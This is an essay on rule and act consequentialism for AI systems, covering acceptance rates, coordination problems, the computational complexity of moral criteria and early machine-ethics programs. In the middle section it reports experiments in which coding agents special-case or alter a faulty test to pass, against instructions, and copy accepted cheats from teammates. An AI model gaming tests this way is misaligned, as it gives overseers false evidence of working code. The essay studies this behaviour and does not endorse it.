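Ridge expects the ideal code to contain conditional rules, which require one thing when nearly everyone accepts good rules and another when few people do. Parfit also came to want rules that would be best across different rates of acceptance, partly to avoid useless sacrifices. Such rules cannot be very precise, since people would have to learn and remember each condition. Hooker and Fletcher also think one such rule would demand too much. If the code required people to do more for strangers when fewer others were helping, anyone who accepted it in a selfish world would have to make enormous sacrifices. They add that comparing just three codes at every whole percentage rate would take 303 calculations. This objection matters less than the others, since Hooker's test also depends on guesswork,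 and Ridge thinks one can often see which code does better at nearly every rate without calculating.

### The rule to prevent disasters

Hooker includes a few general rules that also work when things go badly, instead of a separate rule for each level of acceptance. The most important requires people to prevent disasters, even if they must break a promise or lie to do so. If every option is a disaster, it requires them to prevent the biggest one. Like the rule about doing good for others, it requires sacrifices only up to a limit, which Hooker describes as significant when added up over a whole life.

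These two rules let Hooker and Fletcher answer Ridge's example. Where only 60% accept good rules, the rule about doing good already requires proselytising if it would improve other people's behaviour enough to benefit others, nothing else would do more good, and the sacrifice is not too great. The disaster rule also requires it if so much depends on it that failure would be a disaster.

The disaster rule applies only to large losses, so it is not a general permission to do whatever is best. Under a code with this rule, the care machine may lie to a patient who is about to jump from a window if nothing else will work, but it may not lie to a patient merely because the lie is worth +5. As Smith notes, Hooker cannot let "disaster" cover every net loss, because the rule would then require people to maximise the good. Smaller losses caused by low acceptance therefore need some other remedy.

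A disaster rule must also do enough good to outweigh the burden of teaching it, and on Hooker's test it must do so at 90% acceptance. Suppose that adding one to code A lowers the code's value by 3 because of the extra teaching, but prevents losses of 5 at 90% acceptance and 38 at 50%. Code A is then worth 102 at 90% and 55 at 50%, an average of 78.5, so it now beats code B on both tests. But if the rule prevented losses of only 2 at 90%, the code would do better on Hooker's test without it, no matter how much good the rule would do at 50%. Hooker would presumably answer that disasters are common enough, even in well-behaved societies, to justify the rule.

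### When the value of a code depends on everyone else

Conditional rules create a difficulty that Smith considers fatal to the theory. Suppose three factories stand on a river that can absorb the waste of one factory but not two. Each owner can discharge waste or pay more to burn it. Under a sensible rule, an owner burns the waste if exactly one of the others is discharging, because that will save the river, and otherwise discharges it, because burning would be useless or unnecessary. If all three owners follow this rule, two may burn their waste while the third discharges, and the river stays healthy. But all three may also discharge and still be following the rule, because for each owner the other two are discharging. Universal acceptance thus has two possible outcomes, one very good and one very bad, so G(C, 100%) has no single value.

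Parfit's threshold for the fishermen has the same gap. Each of the 100 should hold back if he believes that at least 11 will. If all of them accept this rule and expect the others to hold back, they all hold back. If they all accept it but expect the others to fish freely, nobody holds back, and nobody has broken the rule.

A rule consequentialist could assign a probability to each pattern and take the expected value. But the probabilities depend on what the owners expect of one another, which the rule doesn't specify. In simple cases the code could add a convention, for example that only the factory furthest downstream may discharge. Smith's objection then looks more like a reason to count the effort of finding and teaching such conventions than a proof that codes have no value.

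Smith's other objection concerns people who reject the code. At 60% acceptance, the other 40% still have to act, and they can reject a rule in many ways. People who reject a duty to repay every debt might repay all except those that would ruin them, or they might kill their creditors. One of Smith's numerical examples has two people, one who accepts the code and one who rejects it. Code X requires an act worth 100. Code Y requires an act worth 90, which a selfish person would also do. The act that conventional morality recommends is worth 10. Visibly breaking the accepted code brings social disapproval, which subtracts 25, and the person who rejects the code feels guilt, which subtracts 5.

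| What the rejecter does | Total under code X | Total under code Y |
|---|---|---|
| Follows self-interest | 100 + 90 − 30 = 160 | 90 + 90 − 5 = 175 |
| Follows conventional morality | 100 + 10 − 30 = 80 | 90 + 10 − 30 = 70 |

Code Y is better if the rejecter is selfish, and code X is better if the rejecter is conventional. Smith sees no principled way to choose between these assumptions and so thinks there is no fact about which code is best. That conclusion seems too strong, because calculating expected value already requires guesses about many unknown facts, and we can study how people behave when they reject a rule. But the example does show that an acceptance rate alone is not enough to evaluate a code.

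### Selecting for one agent or for everyone

Act consequentialists choose a decision procedure for each agent separately, while rule consequentialists choose one for everybody. Hooker calls the first approach individualist and the second collectivist. An individualist may have to prescribe different procedures to people with different abilities or circumstances, but in practice most act consequentialists ignore these differences and recommend much the same rules to everyone.

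The two methods can still give different answers, because one person's choice may do good only in combination with other people's. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), John Harsanyi, an economist and rule utilitarian, argues that this happens because a shared rule, such as the duty to keep promises, affects what people expect of each other, changes their incentives, and coordinates what they do. He uses voting to isolate the coordination effect.

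Wolfgang Schwarz's *Consequentialism and voting* discusses an example that Harsanyi published in 1980. A thousand voters all favour a very desirable measure, which will pass only if they all vote for it. Voting is a minor inconvenience, and the voters cannot communicate. Harsanyi concludes that rule utilitarians would vote and act utilitarians would stay at home.

Suppose the measure has a total benefit of *B* and each trip to the polls is a burden of *c*. An act utilitarian should vote only if *B*, multiplied by the probability that all 999 others vote, is greater than *c*. If each of the others independently has a 99% chance of voting, that probability is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.00004, so *B* would have to be greater than roughly 23,000*c*. Rule utilitarians compare two rules for everyone. If everyone votes, the result is *B* − 1,000*c*, and if everyone stays at home, it is 0, so they will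 vote for any measure with *B* greater than 1,000*c*. When *B* is between 1,000*c* and 23,000*c*, rule utilitarians therefore pass a worthwhile measure that act utilitarians would not.

Schwarz questions Harsanyi's conclusion, and the same calculation shows that it depends on the numbers. If the measure is worth a million trips, the act utilitarians should vote too. If each thinks the others are 99.9% likely to vote, the chance that all 999 will vote rises to about 37%, and *B* need only be about three times *c*. Act utilitarians who trust one another can therefore reach the best result. But if each expects the others to stay at home, each is right to stay at home, and act utilitarianism doesn't determine which expectation they should have.

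Harsanyi's rule utilitarians succeed because all 1,000 of them accept the rule. If only 90% accepted it, as Hooker assumes, and the other 100 stayed at home, 900 people would vote and the measure would still fail. The example therefore supports choosing one rule for everyone only when everyone accepts it or when the outcome doesn't require everyone to take part.

Suppose that 800 votes are enough to pass the measure. Sending all 1,000 voters to the polls would waste up to 200 trips. A better rule would tell each person to vote with a probability of 0.84, for example by drawing a card. If everyone followed it, the measure would pass more than 99.9% of the time and about 160 people could stay at home. But if only 900 people followed it and the others did not vote, there would be about 756 votes and the measure would almost certainly fail. Those 900 would need to vote with a probability of about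 0.92. So the best rule depends on how many people accept it, even when everyone who accepts it follows it perfectly.

In *Utilitarianism and co-operation* (1980), Donald Regan tried to resolve the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism without having to assume a rate. Regan's solution, cooperative utilitarianism, requires each person to cooperate with whoever else is willing, so as to produce the best result possible given what everybody else does. Each person first finds out who is willing to cooperate, then works out how the others will behave, and then does their part in the best joint plan for the cooperators. If all 1,000 voters are willing, they all vote. If one of them certainly will not, the other 999 stay at home to save the trip. The three factory owners would agree that two of them should burn their waste and one should discharge it, which avoids Smith's bad outcome.

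Regan's method uses the actual acceptance rate instead of a hypothetical one, but people can use it only if they can identify one another as cooperators. Harsanyi's voters cannot communicate, so they would have to guess who the cooperators are. A rule everyone has learned beforehand is most useful in that situation.

### Copies, people and other developers' machines

A developer who trains an AI model to have a certain disposition gives that disposition to every copy, so choosing a procedure for one copy is nearly the same decision as choosing it for all of them. A single care machine that told a few helpful lies could rely on the trust that patients have in honest machines, but that trust would disappear if thousands of copies lied in the same circumstances. An act consequentialist developer therefore has to consider the effects of the policy as a whole, much as a rule consequentialist does.

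But the copies share the world with people and with other developers' systems. Suppose that copies of one model make up half of all the agents in a setting, and that all the copies have internalised code A, as have 40% of the other agents. The overall acceptance rate is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%. If the values of codes A and B change linearly between 50% and 90% acceptance, then at 70% A is worth 60 and B is worth 75. So the developer still has reason to train the copies on B, even though all of them have internalised A.

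A rule consequentialist also has to decide whether machines and people should share a code at all. Hooker's exclusion of people with altered natures suggests that machines need a separate calculation, and some rule consequentialists already select different codes for different groups. The difference in how people and machines are taught is a strong reason for separate codes. Parents and schools must teach every generation of children, and must overcome a natural partiality that a model need not share. A developer can train a model once and copy it. In the earlier example, teaching took 15 off code A's score and 3 off B's, so B won by 87 to 85. If training a machine took only 1 off each, A would win by 99 to 89 at the same 90% rate. More complicated rules also become practical, but only up to a point, because patients still have to know what to expect from a care machine and cannot rely on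 a rule with fifty exceptions that they have never learned.

A shared disposition can be a disadvantage when a good result requires agents to act differently. If 1,000 copies receive the same information and always respond to it the same way, either all of them vote or none do. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment with this structure. Groups of nine agents could complete all eight jobs only if at least six agents chose one option and at least two chose the other. In some groups every member saw the same number, and in others each member saw a different one. For one model, seeing different numbers barely changed how often agents chose the more popular option (158 times out of 216, against 160 with a shared number). But the different numbers led members of the same group to choose differently, and nine of the 24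 groups completed every job. A common code for copies may therefore need something like the voters' cards, which let agents follow one rule and still act differently.

Identical copies can also have an acceptance rate between 0% and 100%. Smith counts acceptance over occasions as well as over agents, since a person may treat a rule as binding on some occasions and not on others. For copies of one model, only the occasions vary. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, shows how much they can matter. In 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task. Agents cheated if they passed the faulty test by special-casing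 it or changing it.

When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Some agents cheated without seeing an example. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, when about 4 would be expected to. Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

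Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 planted honest ones. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

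Testing these agents one at a time would have given a compliance rate of 93%, slightly above Hooker's rate, and a badly wrong picture of how they behave in teams. Hooker and Ridge both fix an acceptance rate and work out what follows, but in Vaid's networks compliance changed as agents watched one another. However, these results do not establish the right weights for the formula. Vaid measured obedience to one instruction, not internalisation of a code, and did not compare the value of different codes. Most of the experiments also began with a planted cheat, and every honest agent was bound to fail a test. The models also behaved differently from one another, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

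Agents can also follow their instructions and still do badly as a group because they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios across four simulated settings and up to five models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and teams without messaging achieved 7%. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

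These agents resemble Parfit's two parents, who each save one of their own children when together they could have saved more. The study provides little evidence about acceptance rates, because Paliskara and colleagues changed whether one agent or many made the decisions, not the share of agents that followed a given code. A coordinator also sees every request at once, so part of its advantage comes from information rather than a better rule.

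Their attempts to repair the teams come closer to testing the choice of one rule for everyone. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents for urgent patients had to get them appointments in time, and the clinic had to rebook anyone they displaced. The researchers then told all the agents to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. With Opus 5, these shared instructions raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the central coordinator.

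A common rule helped less when agents had to coordinate a group order or booking. House rules against overriding other users' requests and checking out too early improved the Claude teams' results but left them well below the coordinator's. Often, the agent placing the order had not yet received the message it needed. The researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, and 45.5% succeeded with no changes, compared with 73.1% when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Even full acceptance of the rules would not have supplied the missing message, so a code's value at a given rate of acceptance also depends on the system in which its followers work.

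## Why a machine cannot simply compute the criterion

A developer who accepts an act or a rule criterion might try to avoid choosing a decision procedure by giving the machine the criterion and letting it calculate. Machines don't get tired and need not favour themselves, so some of Hooker's reasons against calculation apply to them less. But four obstacles remain: the machine may not know all its options, it may not know their possible outcomes or how likely those are, nobody may have settled how to value the outcomes, and the calculation may take too long. Faster hardware directly helps only with the last, and often not by much.

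### Options, predictions and values

Suppose the care machine is deciding what to tell a frightened patient. Telling the truth is worth 0 and lying is worth −8, so an exact calculation favours the truth. But asking the patient how much they want to know might be worth +4. If that option isn't on the machine's list, calculating the value of the other two won't reveal it. The list can't be complete, because a machine that can speak freely could say an unlimited number of things.

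Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that a consequentialist needs to know how much information is enough for a decision and how much of the future counts. In some systems, such as the weather, tiny initial differences produce large differences later, so a faster computer can't make up for missing measurements.

Disagreement about values is a different problem, because it may persist even when all the facts are known. If one way of dividing a nurse's time gives two patients 10 and 2 units of well-being, and another gives them 5 each, a utilitarian prefers the first, by 12 to 10. But Hooker describes other consequentialists who give priority to the worse off, or who want everyone to reach a sufficient level, and they may prefer the second. People also disagree about risk. One act in Stenseke's paper has a 20% chance of an outcome worth −2 and an 80% chance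 of one worth 4, so its expected value is 2.8. If the alternative is an act certain to be worth 1, maximising expected value selects the gamble, while choosing the option with the best worst case selects the certain act. The two calculations take about the same time, so speed is no reason to prefer either.

Even when a calculation is easy, its inputs may be unavailable. Stenseke works out that checking two acts against five preferences for each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion computations. A machine doing a billion computations per second would finish in 80 seconds, but collecting the preferences would take much longer.

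### How fast the search grows

Suppose the machine knows every option, what each would lead to and how good the result would be. It still has to compare whole plans, because the value of an act often depends on what the machine does next. If there are 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years. A machine a thousand times as fast would need about three years, but adding three more steps would bring the time back to 3,200 years.

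Stenseke studies this problem by imagining an oracle, a device that gives the value of any act or plan in a single operation, so the machine only has to compare values and doesn't have to predict anything. Finding the best of *n* single acts takes *n* queries. If the machine has to query, say, pleasure, fairness and trust separately, and the three values add up, it needs 3*n* queries. The number of queries becomes unmanageable when the machine can combine acts into plans, even though Stenseke allows each act to appear only once in a plan.

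| Possible acts | Plans of one or two acts, in any order | Plans of any length, in any order | Plans of any length, if order matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The third column is 2ⁿ − 1, and the last grows roughly as *n*!, the product of all the whole numbers up to *n*. Order often matters. For example, calling a patient's family before telling the patient the diagnosis is different from calling them afterward.

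These figures assume that the machine may be unable to infer the value of one plan from the value of another, so it has to check every plan. The exponential growth comes from interactions between acts. If the values of separate acts added up and order made no difference, the machine could check each of the 20 acts once and do all those with a positive value.

### What uncertainty adds

Without an oracle, the machine has to predict outcomes itself. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which ones directly affect the probabilities of others. Stenseke gives an example with eight variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the railway staff are stressed, whether there is a runaway trolley and whether somebody pulls a lever. A computer can use the network to calculate, for example, how likely a collision is on a public holiday.

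Computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is easy with eight yes-or-no variables, which have only 2⁸ = 256 combinations. For large networks of arbitrary shape, the problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can verify a "yes" in polynomial time when given the solution. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as *n*², and computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if such an algorithm solves it. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, although this conjecture (P ≠ NP) is unproved. Even approximating the probabilities to within a guaranteed error is NP-hard.

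Restricting the network can make the problem tractable. If the variables form a chain, so that each depends only on the one before it, the number of steps grows as *nv*², where *n* is the number of variables and *v* the number of values each can take. Fast approximations also exist for networks with no probabilities close to 0. But Stenseke warns that a restricted network may misrepresent the causes. Excluding small probabilities is especially problematic for moral decisions because it leaves out rare disasters.

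Decisions over time are harder still, because a machine that sees only part of its situation has to plan how to learn more as well as what to do. Finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. With no limit on steps, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

Stenseke also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children's moods and positions change even when nobody is watching. A care machine with more patients than it can visit at once has the same problem. Finding the best way to divide its attention is PSPACE-hard, and so is determining whether any policy would achieve more than nothing, which rules out a general guarantee of coming close to the best. Guarantees are possible in a relaxed version, where the limit on how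 many children the babysitters can watch has to hold only on average.

### What worst-case results leave open

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This seems right, at least if P ≠ NP and a perfect machine is one that would efficiently find the best act in every possible case. But the conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a proof that a problem is NP-hard implies only that any fast algorithm will fail on some inputs. It doesn't show how common those inputs are, or whether a machine in a hospital would ever encounter one.

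Real problems often have a structure that makes them easier. In the example of 20 steps with 10 options each, if the value of a choice at one step doesn't depend on the choices at the others, the machine can find the best sequence with 10 × 20 = 200 evaluations. Suppose instead that the choices interact, but all that matters at each step is which of 1,000 possible situations the machine is in. The machine can then work backwards from the last step, recording the best option in each situation. This takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 evaluations, still far fewer than the 10²⁰ possible sequences.

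Stenseke acknowledges several of these limits. Intractability hardly matters if the inputs stay small, and some NP-hard problems become slow to solve only as one part of the input grows. The paper focuses on exact solutions because the theory requires the best act, and because anyone who accepts an approximation has to justify how close it must be. For example, the best approximation might be worth only 50 when the optimum is worth 100.

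This is a reasonable approach to the criterion, because on a maximising theory an act even slightly worse than the best is wrong. But it is a poor reason to reject a decision procedure. If a patient needs urgent treatment, a method that finds an act worth 50 in time is better than one that finds an act worth 100 after the patient has died. Machines can also perform extremely well without any guarantee of finding the best option. No program can search the whole game of Go, yet programs play it better than any human. Stenseke rightly adds that games are a favourable case, because they have clear rules and an agreed score.

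### The argument from the halting problem

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (Passamonti 2024) bases a broader argument on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on itself and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

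Passamonti imagines a military drone that has inferred its moral principles from data and is on its way to bomb an airbase. It is committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. When civilians gather near the target, it has to decide again whether to strike. If the new calculation never ends, the drone will carry out its earlier decision to strike. Passamonti argues that no "Moral Checking Machine" could determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and concludes that the drone isn't a moral agent because there is no guarantee that it always will.

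The theorem doesn't support this conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but engineers need to check only the program they have built, and they can build one that is certain to stop. They could give the drone two seconds to calculate and have it abort the strike if it hasn't finished. The drone in the example strikes by default only because its designers chose that default. Passamonti's argument also relies on the inscrutability of principles learned from data, but a neural network that performs a fixed number of operations for each output will always finish, even if no one understands what it has learned.

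A time limit guarantees that the machine reaches a decision, but the decision may be a bad one. Stenseke also cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's undecidability result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For example, no method could check all possible programs to see whether they ever recommend a lie. Checking one particular program may still be possible, and designers can make that easier by keeping the program simple. Passamonti concedes that many of the drone's decisions would be computable, and leaves open how far the argument applies to machines whose designers write the rules.

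### Rules that are hard to choose and cheap to follow

Rule utilitarianism's criterion is even harder to compute than act utilitarianism's, although following a rule usually takes little computation. Suppose a population consists of one person with a single decision to make. If codes can be as specific as one likes, the best code for that population prescribes the best act. A general method for finding ideal codes would therefore have to find best acts, and also work for populations of billions.

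If a code can include or omit each of 30 candidate rules, there are 2³⁰ possible codes, or about 1.07 billion. Evaluating each code at every whole percentage rate of acceptance from 0% to 100% would take about 108 billion evaluations, far more than the 303 that Hooker and Fletcher objected to. Using a fixed rate of 90% would reduce the number to 1.07 billion, but each evaluation would still require predicting how a whole population would behave after learning the code, including the people who reject it.

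The members of a population also know different things. Stenseke reports that finding the best joint plan for several cooperating agents with different information is NEXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, even if P = NP. Rule consequentialists face a somewhat different problem. They consider only codes that people could learn, which leaves far fewer possibilities, but they can't assume that everyone will cooperate.

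Since the 1990s, computer scientists have worked on a similar task, designing "social laws" that restrict what the agents in a system may do. According to *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025), the difficulty of designing such laws ranges from NP-complete to beyond exponential time, depending on how the problem is set up. Learning rules from examples is also hard. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to construct a norm that correctly sorts recorded behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, or to find the smallest revision of an existing norm that does so.

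One version of the social-law problem weighs the costs of implementing a law against its benefits, which brings it close to rule consequentialism. But according to *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026), the field has traditionally assumed that all agents obey whatever law the designer selects, and relaxing that assumption has been an urgent problem. Hooker, Ridge and Smith disagree about the cases this assumption excludes, where some agents disobey.

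Once someone has chosen the rules, following them can take very little computation. Stenseke reports a comparison by Lindner and colleagues (2020) of how hard it is to decide whether a plan of action is permissible under different moral theories. The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the problem for a theory that forbids certain kinds of act, while the task is PSPACE-complete for utilitarianism. At the extreme, a machine could store the right response to every possible situation and look it up in one step, though the table would be impossibly large.

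Some rules still require a lot of interpretation. "Do not harm others" is fairly clear for a self-driving car, where it mostly means not hitting anyone, but a robot in a classroom can harm children in many different ways. Hooker's rule about preventing disasters also requires some prediction, but the machine only has to look for large losses, which may be easier to recognise than small differences in value.

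A developer can also spread the work of choosing a code over all the decisions that machines later make with it. If the search takes 10¹⁵ operations and the machines make a billion decisions, each decision accounts for a million operations. Skipping the search and adopting familiar rules would take less computation. Stenseke calls the assumption behind this "optimistic conservatism", because it presumes there were good reasons for the rules people already have, when an alternative that nobody evaluated might be much better.

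### Choosing a program instead of an act

Stenseke knows the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure, but wonders what use a moral theory is if it can't inform decisions. Work in artificial intelligence suggests one answer, which is that people can use the theory to choose between programs even if no program can compute its verdicts in time.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) distinguishes several meanings of "rational". A perfectly rational machine always takes the act with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived. Finding that act takes time, so no machine can be perfectly rational except in a trivial environment. A *calculatively* rational machine eventually finds the act that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and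 lose on the clock.

A natural improvement is to let the machine judge whether further thought is worthwhile. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the computation, and the machine acts when no computation has a positive value. If each step of a search carries a penalty of 4, and the first three steps would improve the decision by 10, 6 and 3, only the first two are worth taking.

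| Search steps | Total improvement | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 19 | 12 | 7 |

The machine should stop after two steps, even though the third would lead to a better decision. But if a fourth step would add another 9, all four together would produce a net gain of 28 − 16 = 12, so the machine should continue through the third step even though that step alone would lower the net gain. The definition allows for this because it includes the best computations that could follow.

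The machine can reason like this only if it can estimate the gains. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (2024), a paper on robot planning, notes that the value of a computation is itself difficult to compute, so researchers look for ways to approximate it. Estimates also take time. If working out whether a step is worthwhile reduces the net gain by 1, a machine that checks before each of the three steps loses 3 and ends up with 5. A machine that always searches for two steps and then acts would get 8, though this fixed rule would do worse if the useful number of steps varied a lot between decisions. Critics raised this regress against act utilitarians.

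Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by optimising the program instead of the single act or the single course of deliberation. They call a machine *bounded optimal* if it runs the program that does best given its hardware and the environments it is likely to face:

l* = argmax over l ∈ L(M) of Σ_E p(E) × V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and p(E) is the probability that it will be in environment E. V(*l*, M, E) is the value of everything that happens when M runs program *l* in that environment. "Argmax" means the program with the highest sum. The formula doesn't need a separate penalty for computation time, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs, so a slow program produces worse results.

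A best program always exists, since a finite machine can run only a finite number of programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so it can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results at tournament chess. Finding it is harder than showing that it exists, and Russell and Subramanian wrote that they could not yet say which one it was.

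They did prove which programs are best in some simple settings, using an automatic mail sorter as their illustration. In one example, three rules for choosing an act take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their recommendations are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine has exactly eight seconds, it should run only the slowest rule and get 0.7. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first ten seconds. The slowest rule then finishes in time in only 30% of cases, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the rules from fastest to slowest is worth 0.25, because the machine has an answer worth 0.2 after two seconds and one worth 0.5 after seven. Passamonti's drone could work the same way. Its answer under a quick rule would be to abort whenever people appear near the target, and a slower analysis would replace that answer if it finished in time.

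As in the choice between care machines, the designer uses the utility function to compare programs, and the machine itself doesn't have to represent it. Russell and Subramanian compare their approach to the shift from act to rule utilitarianism, although they note that philosophers made that shift because of conflicts between individual and social rationality, not because right acts are hard to compute. The comparison is loose because bounded optimality selects a program for one machine and treats everybody else as part of the environment, much as an act consequentialist selects a procedure for one agent.

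In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) makes the stronger claim that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a system with limited computing power. He argues that we can ask only how to configure the system so that it does best on average. An act utilitarian can agree with him about how to build machines and still reject his claim about rational action, because if a lie would have been best for a patient, that is true whether or not any program could have worked it out in time.

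More computing power doesn't always lead to better results. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma a fixed number of times, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that cooperation can be stable if the players are simple machines with too little memory to count the rounds. Russell and Subramanian treat this as essentially a result about bounded optimality, with a limit on memory instead of speed.

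Bounded optimality accounts for limits on computation but leaves the other obstacles to the designers, who still have to give the machine a useful set of options, estimate how likely each environment is, and decide what counts as a good result. They have more time for this than a machine in the middle of a conversation, and they can test different programs on sample cases before choosing one.

### Total value and the number of right acts

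The formula for bounded optimality adds up the value of acts, regardless of how many were the best available. Hooker compares a procedure that produces 990 best acts and 10 disasters with one that produces 1,000 slightly suboptimal acts. Suppose that each best act is worth 10, each slightly suboptimal act 9, and each disaster −1,000. The first procedure then totals 990 × 10 − 10 × 1,000 = −100, while the second totals 1,000 × 9 = 9,000 without ever finding the best act. With these values for the other acts, the second procedure is better whenever each disaster is worse than −90.

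An act consequentialist could still insist on the procedure that leads to the most right acts. Hooker uses this possibility to separate act consequentialism from *global* consequentialism, which evaluates everything, including decision procedures, by the value it produces. Someone who ranks procedures by how many right acts they lead to accepts act consequentialism but rejects global consequentialism. Hooker thinks ranking them by total value is truer to the spirit of consequentialism.

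Total value is harder to measure when much of it depends on rare events. If 1% of a program's acts are disasters and they occur at random, a test of 50 acts has a 61% chance of including none. If the test includes none, the program will appear to be worth 10 per act, more than the safer program's 9. The designers would have to test about 300 acts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

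## Rule-utilitarian programs and written principles for language models

Under bounded optimality, the designers use the utility function to choose between programs. The earliest programs in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral judgment into machines, instead contained the criterion of right action themselves.

### Jeremy, an act-utilitarian calculator

In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, working with Chris Armen, wrote a program called Jeremy, after Bentham. It advises a person choosing between several acts. The user enters each act and the people it would affect, then estimates how intense each person's pleasure or displeasure would be, from 2 to −2, how many days it would last, and how likely it is. Jeremy multiplies the three numbers for each person, adds up the results for each act, and recommends the act with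 the highest total.

Suppose a nurse has to tell a patient that an operation has been postponed, and can do it today or wait until tomorrow, when the surgeon can explain why. If the patient hears today, they will probably be mildly upset for two days (−1 × 2 × 0.9 = −1.8), but their daughter can cancel a long drive (1 × 1 × 1 = 1), for a total of −0.8. If the nurse waits, the patient will be upset for one day (−0.9) and the daughter will probably make the trip for nothing (−1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8), for a total of −1.7. Jeremy recommends telling the patient today. If the nurse had guessed four days of upset instead of two, the first total would have been −2.6, and Jeremy would have recommended waiting.

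The Andersons thought a machine could follow act utilitarianism better than people do because it makes no arithmetic mistakes, has no friends or family to favour, and can prompt the user to consider overlooked acts. Their program, Jeremy, uses the act-utilitarian calculation as both its criterion of right action and its entire decision procedure. But the user must first do the difficult part, which is to supply the acts and every estimate. A nurse who wants to put off an unpleasant conversation can therefore get Jeremy to recommend doing so by entering an estimate that favours delay.

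The Andersons accepted that act utilitarianism can sacrifice one person's rights for a greater total good and that it ignores what people deserve for their past actions. They turned instead to machines that balance several duties, including one that learned a principle for eldercare from ethicists' judgments about cases.

The Andersons also adopted the philosopher James Moor's distinction between *implicit* and *explicit* ethical agents. An implicit agent behaves well because its designers built it to, while an explicit agent represents ethical principles and reasons from them. Jeremy is explicit, and a care machine with a built-in rule against lying could be implicit. The Andersons preferred explicit agents because only they can justify a decision by citing a principle. That is a good reason if the principle an agent cites is the one that produced its decision. Anyone can confirm this for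 Jeremy by checking its sum, but it is much harder to confirm for a language model.

### Adding up the instances of a rule

*Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computing and lists seven that apply utilitarianism in a framework, including the one on Jeremy. Another of the seven, *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017), has separate clauses for act and rule utilitarianism. It criticizes many earlier programs for containing moral verdicts instead of working them out. In one, the programmers stated directly which acts counted as intentional killing.

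Berreby and colleagues used Answer Set Programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and logical rules and a solver works out what follows. One module simulates the events after each act, and a second traces which of them the act caused. A third gives each event a weight. It multiplies together the number of people affected, a weight for their group and a weight for the value at stake, then subtracts the bad effects from the good. The last module classifies acts as permissible or impermissible under a moral theory.

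For rule utilitarianism, the programmer declares a rule and lists the acts that are instances of it. The program then computes

W(R) = Σ w(a), over every act *a* that is an instance of rule R

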